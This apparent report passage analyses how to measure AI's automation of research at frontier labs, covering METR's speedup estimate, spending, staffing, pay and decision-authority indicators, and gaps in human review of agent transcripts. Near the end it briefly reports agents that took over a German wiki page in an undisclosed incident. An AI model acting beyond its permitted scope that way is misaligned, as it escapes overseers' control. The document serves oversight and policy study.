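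A direct way to separate these causes would be to trace each improvement in a recent model back to its origin. Anthropic said in April that it had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and that they had received no significant help from the models of the time. The company could repeat this for each new model, with an outside group choosing which improvements to examine. Credit would still be hard to divide when a person had the idea and AI cut the time needed to test it from three months to a week.

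### How surprising the estimate was

METR's result surprised several experienced forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project had published new forecasts less than three months earlier. Even its most aggressive model put the chance below 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

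Such a low prior probability is a reason for some caution. If someone had given that outcome a 4% chance, and METR's evidence was ten times as likely if it was true as if it was false, they should raise their estimate to about 30%. To reach 80%, the evidence would have to be about 100 times as likely if the outcome was true. Nobody outside Anthropic can judge how strong the evidence is while the company keeps most of it private.

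But a forecasting model can also be badly wrong, and there was a sign of this before METR's estimate. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published about six weeks before his post, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts substantially and cited METR's report as the biggest single reason. They also used METR's estimate to choose which runs of their model to trust, so their new forecasts don't independently confirm it.

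### What a doubled pace implies for full substitution

METR's estimate measures Anthropic's progress with its researchers still there. To see what the removal test would require, suppose that methods and compute normally each contribute 0.5 to a pace of 1, and that AI has doubled the pace to 2. Compute still contributes 0.5, so methods now contribute 1.5. If the researchers left and methods stopped improving, progress would fall by 75%. The remaining 25% would come from training the lab's existing recipes with more compute.

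To pass the test, the lab would have to keep its pace above 1.5, so methods would have to contribute more than 1. That is two-thirds of what they contribute now. Assuming labor and experiment compute are equally important, this would take 44% of the current effective labor. If the current labor is nine times what the staff could do without AI, then AI working alone would have to do about four times as much as the staff could without it.

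METR's estimate of the pace doesn't show whether AI could do that much alone. Anthropic had no work at AL5 in August, which suggests that AI couldn't yet do so there.

Faster progress will probably bring full substitution sooner, if AI can reach it by continuing to improve in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers is 30 AECI points better than its current models. Anthropic would need two years to build it at the old rate of about 15 points a year, but about one year at 29 points a year, and less if the pace keeps rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

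## Signs of substitution in a lab's spending, staffing and decisions

If AI were replacing a lab's researchers, the change should also appear in what the lab buys, whom it hires and who approves its experiments. A lab can record these things without removing any researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some come from tests, surveys and trials, and others come from a lab's ordinary records, such as those of its budget, headcount and researchers' time, and the list of actions AI agents may take without approval.

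Many of these metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. If one human task is holding up everything else, automating it could also speed up research dramatically but change the metrics only slightly.

### The capital share of research spending

The capital share is the percentage of a lab's R&D spending that goes to computing power:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

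As AI takes over work, a lab should spend less on people and more on chips to run AI, so the share should rise. Chan and colleagues consider it easy to calculate, since companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes. But the share also rises when a lab simply buys more chips for experiments, as these invented figures (in millions of dollars) illustrate:

| | Salaries | Experiments and training | Running AI agents | Capital share | AI share of labor spending |
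|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 75 | 5 | 80% | 20% |
| After buying more chips | 20 | 175 | 5 | 90% | 20% |
| After replacing half the staff | 10 | 75 | 15 | 90% | 60% |

The last two rows have the same capital share, though only one of the labs has replaced anyone. The last column distinguishes them by showing spending on agents as a share of spending on agents and salaries. Calculating it requires a breakdown of compute by use, which is another of the 14 metrics.

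Buying more chips can raise a lab's capital share a lot, even if AI does none of the research. Suppose a lab spends two-thirds of its R&D budget on compute. If its compute spending grows 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, as OpenAI's did between 2022 and 2025, and pay stays the same, its capital share will reach 89% after three years. Higher chip prices have a similar effect. If chips become 25% more expensive and a lab buys as many as before, a capital share of 80% becomes 83%.

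The AI share of labor spending can also understate substitution when AI is cheap. Suppose AI does nine of a lab's ten equally large tasks at 1% of what people cost, and the lab needs all ten in fixed proportions. AI then does 90% of the work but accounts for only about 8% of labor spending. Once AI can also do the tenth task and the staff leave, its share jumps to 100%. A lab could therefore be one task away from full substitution while still spending about 92% of its labor budget on people.

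OpenAI's figures on agent use give a rough idea of current AI spending per researcher. At public prices, the median researcher's use in August was worth at least $150,000 a year, assuming 250 working days. By November, Udinmwen reports, top researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day, or $5.75 million a year. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year (an invented figure), AI would make up about 13% of labor spending in the first case and 85% in the second. OpenAI presumably pays less than the public price to run the agents, but it also gives up whatever it could have earned by selling that computing power.

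A researcher who spends heavily on AI agents isn't necessarily easy to replace. If they run a hundred agents on one idea that nobody else would have chosen, they may be the person the lab most needs.

### How researchers spend their time

Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what is on researchers' screens. It would separate direct research, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, from time spent instructing AI and reviewing its output. They would count a shift from direct research to supervising AI as strong evidence of automation.

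The time researchers spend directing and checking agents should rise at first, then eventually fall as agents improve and need less of both. If researchers spend 30% of their week directing agents, the lab could be on either side of the peak, and only the trend would show which.

Even a decline in how much a lab checks AI's work is ambiguous, because a lab under pressure might stop checking before the AI is reliable. Counting the errors people find doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since people who check less also find fewer errors. A lab could instead plant known flaws and see how many get through, as Pistillo and colleagues propose. The US Transportation Security Administration does something similar when it projects fake weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images.

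Screen records also miss thinking that happens away from a computer. A researcher who works out next year's main experiment during a walk would appear to have done nothing, and this kind of work is the last that AI has to replace.

### Counting agents and code

Labs have published more about activity than about spending or time. At OpenAI, agents' total running time was still below human working time before June 2026, but it reached 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August and 5.7 by November. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and parallel agents all count, according to eWeek. One agent running day and night adds three agent-workdays every 24 hours, so the ratio was equivalent to about one such agent per researcher in August and about two in November.

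At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

These figures show that both companies have adopted agents very quickly, but they measure volume, which a better model can even reduce. If a new model finishes in one hour what used to take four, OpenAI's ratio falls from 5.7 to 1.4 if researchers give it the same tasks, but stays at 5.7 if they run four attempts at each one. Similarly, if Anthropic's 30,000 agents spend 80% of their time waiting for people, as Claude sessions do on average, only about 6,000 are working at any moment.

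A single project can also greatly raise the ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays without making researchers any easier to replace. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which is 110,000 agent-workdays if they all ran throughout. In an organization with 1,000 researchers, that project would have added about 30 agent-workdays per human workday while it lasted.

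The code share has the opposite problem. It can rise by at most another ten percentage points, even if people go from making most of the research decisions to making none. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of employees' combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT. That share can hardly rise, however much better Codex gets at research.

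Pistillo and colleagues conclude that such measures are saturated or soon will be, and that any ratio of AI work to human work will be inflated from now on. OpenAI also acknowledges that the link between the amount of code and research progress is uncertain.

### Hiring and pay

A lab's headcount could rise at first as AI improves, even though a lab that AI could run would need fewer researchers. As long as people do the tasks that limit the lab's overall progress, AI makes their work more valuable, which gives the lab good reason to hire more of them. Chan and colleagues therefore want headcount broken down by team and seniority. AI tends to take over well-specified tasks first, so junior hiring should weaken before senior hiring.

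OpenAI's staff growth between 2022 and 2025 came mostly before agents did much of the work, so it is useful as a baseline but can't show how agents have affected hiring. Slower growth in 2026 could mean that agents were replacing people, or that the company had less money or a different strategy.

Pay should react more sharply for the few researchers who choose a lab's direction. What such a person is worth depends on how much compute their choices direct, and on how much better those choices are than what AI would have chosen. Suppose a researcher's choices make the lab's compute 1% more productive:

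| Annual research compute | Gain from the researcher's choices | Gain from AI's choices | Most the lab should pay for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1% | 0% | $20 million |
| $20 billion | 1% | 0.5% | $100 million |
| $40 billion | 1% | 0.9% | $40 million |
| $40 billion | 1% | 1% | Nothing |

The researcher's value rises at first because compute grows faster than AI closes the gap in judgement. It peaks while the researcher is still the last bottleneck, then drops quickly. In this example, it falls by more than half before AI fully matches the researcher.

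For other researchers, the effect on pay depends on how easily labor can replace experiment compute (σ). Suppose AI makes everyone ten times as productive, and pay is proportional to what one more researcher would add. If labor and compute have equal weights and the lab's compute stays fixed, pay rises 3.2-fold at σ = 1 and about 1.4-fold at σ = 0.71. At σ = 0.5 it falls by two-thirds, because the lab already has more labor than its chips can use. If compute also grows tenfold, pay rises tenfold at any σ.

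Once AI can do all of a person's work, no lab needs to pay that person more than the AI costs. But pay could stay high for some time. If one lab reaches full substitution and keeps its AI to itself, its competitors will still bid for researchers. The lab might also keep paying its own staff so that they don't take its secrets elsewhere. Top researchers' pay is therefore a better indicator for the whole industry than for any one lab. Money from optimistic investors can also raise pay without any change in what AI can do.

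### Who makes the decisions

People still make the main decisions. Staff at OpenAI set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the most consequential approvals across frontier companies still come from senior people and bodies, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees.

A person can sign off on a decision that AI has largely made. Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey whenever a lab approves something important, such as a large training run. Researchers would report whether AI came up with the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, so the lab should compare their answers with its records.

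The amount of compute that agents may use without approval is harder to misreport. Pistillo and colleagues single it out as especially important because it limits what agents can do with their own ideas. A lab should report the total and the largest run allowed. If agents control 40% of experiment compute but can't spend more than $10,000 on one run, they can refine details but can't test whether a new idea works at scale.

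The share of time an agent spends waiting for people is an imperfect sign of how much a lab still depends on them. An agent that works for one hour and waits four hours for approval is idle 80% of the time. If a new model does the same work in 15 minutes, the idle share rises to 94%, although the lab depends on its people exactly as much as before. If the lab then stops requiring approval, the idle share falls to zero, whether or not the agent was ready to work alone.

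Human review of agents' behavior is already rare. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. This share falls whenever the lab runs more agents, so it is another measure of the volume of agent activity. But it also suggests that people could not take over the reviewing if the monitors failed.

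Some approvals may stay with people permanently. Pistillo and colleagues want each company to list the decisions it will never delegate and to report any case where an agent made one anyway. Anthropic is considering a requirement for people to approve certain decisions, but it hasn't said which. Such a list records who has the authority to decide, so it could stay the same long after AI was able to do the work.

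A lab could check whether people's changes to agents' proposals still help by running a random sample of small experiments both with and without the changes. If the changes stopped producing better results, people would no longer be adding much to decisions of that size. Larger decisions would need a separate test, because a lab can't afford to run its biggest experiments twice.

### What to expect at each stage

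| Indicator | Well before full substitution | Near it | After it | Likeliest false signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | High and rising | Very high | Near 100% if staff leave | More chips for experiments |
| AI share of labor spending | Low | Rising, or still low if AI is cheap | Near 100% if staff leave | Heavy agent use on low-value work |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | From below 1 to several | Very high | Unlimited as staff leave | Duplicate or slow agents |
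| Code written by AI | Rising | Near 100% | Near 100% | AI codes what people specify |
| Time spent directing and checking AI | Rising | Falling from its peak | Little or none needed | Careless checking |
| Research headcount | Stable or rising | Uncertain, with fewer junior hires | Falls if the company chooses | Budget cuts |
| Elite pay | Rising | Peaks, then falls | Near the cost of equivalent AI | Changes in investor funding |
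| Share of time agents wait for people | Rising | High until approvals end | Near zero if approvals end | Approvals dropped too early |
| Compute agents control | Small runs | Larger runs and a growing share | Nearly all, if the company allows it | Competitive pressure to delegate |
| Benefit of human changes to AI's proposals | Large | Small | None | Tests limited to small experiments |

AI's share of the code is already about what we would expect near full substitution, but the main decisions are still made as they would be well before that point. The decisions deserve more weight because they are probably among the last tasks AI will take over.

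Looking at several signs together can rule out some false signals. Budget cuts could explain falling pay for top researchers, but not while spending on compute and agents is rising quickly. If human changes to large proposals have also stopped improving them, substitution is the most likely explanation.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can follow headcount and hiring through sources such as LinkedIn, and can roughly estimate how much companies spend on different uses of compute. Only the lab can see how its researchers spend their time, how long its AI agents wait, how much compute the agents control and how often people change the agents' proposals. Much of this is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate detailed compute use and AI's role in major decisions as the most sensitive, and suggest that companies report this information to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide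 totals.

Industry-wide figures would protect labs' secrets, but they could hide a lab where substitution is much further along than at the others. If agents control 90% of experiment compute at one lab and 10% at each of four others of the same size, the average is only 26%.

Most of what the public knows about these signs comes from reports that labs publish voluntarily. In November, OpenAI added figures on agent use relative to labor costs and on how researchers spend their time, both close to what Chan and colleagues had proposed. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But a company chooses what to publish, and it might understate automation to avoid regulation. Two days after OpenAI's September report, Fortune (2026) described evidence that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which its agents took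 over a German wiki page. Even under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, some material was redacted, and a planned check on how much compute went to safety was dropped partway through.

Existing laws cover little of this. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and New York requires safety documents. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require safety frameworks nationally. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed to send safety reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require specific information on how much of their research companies have delegated to AI.

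They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a reporting standard quickly, with independent assessors checking the figures. Their first version would cover human review, automation levels, the compute that agents control and the decisions reserved for people. It would leave out the capital share and headcount, which Chan and colleagues consider relatively straightforward for companies to report.
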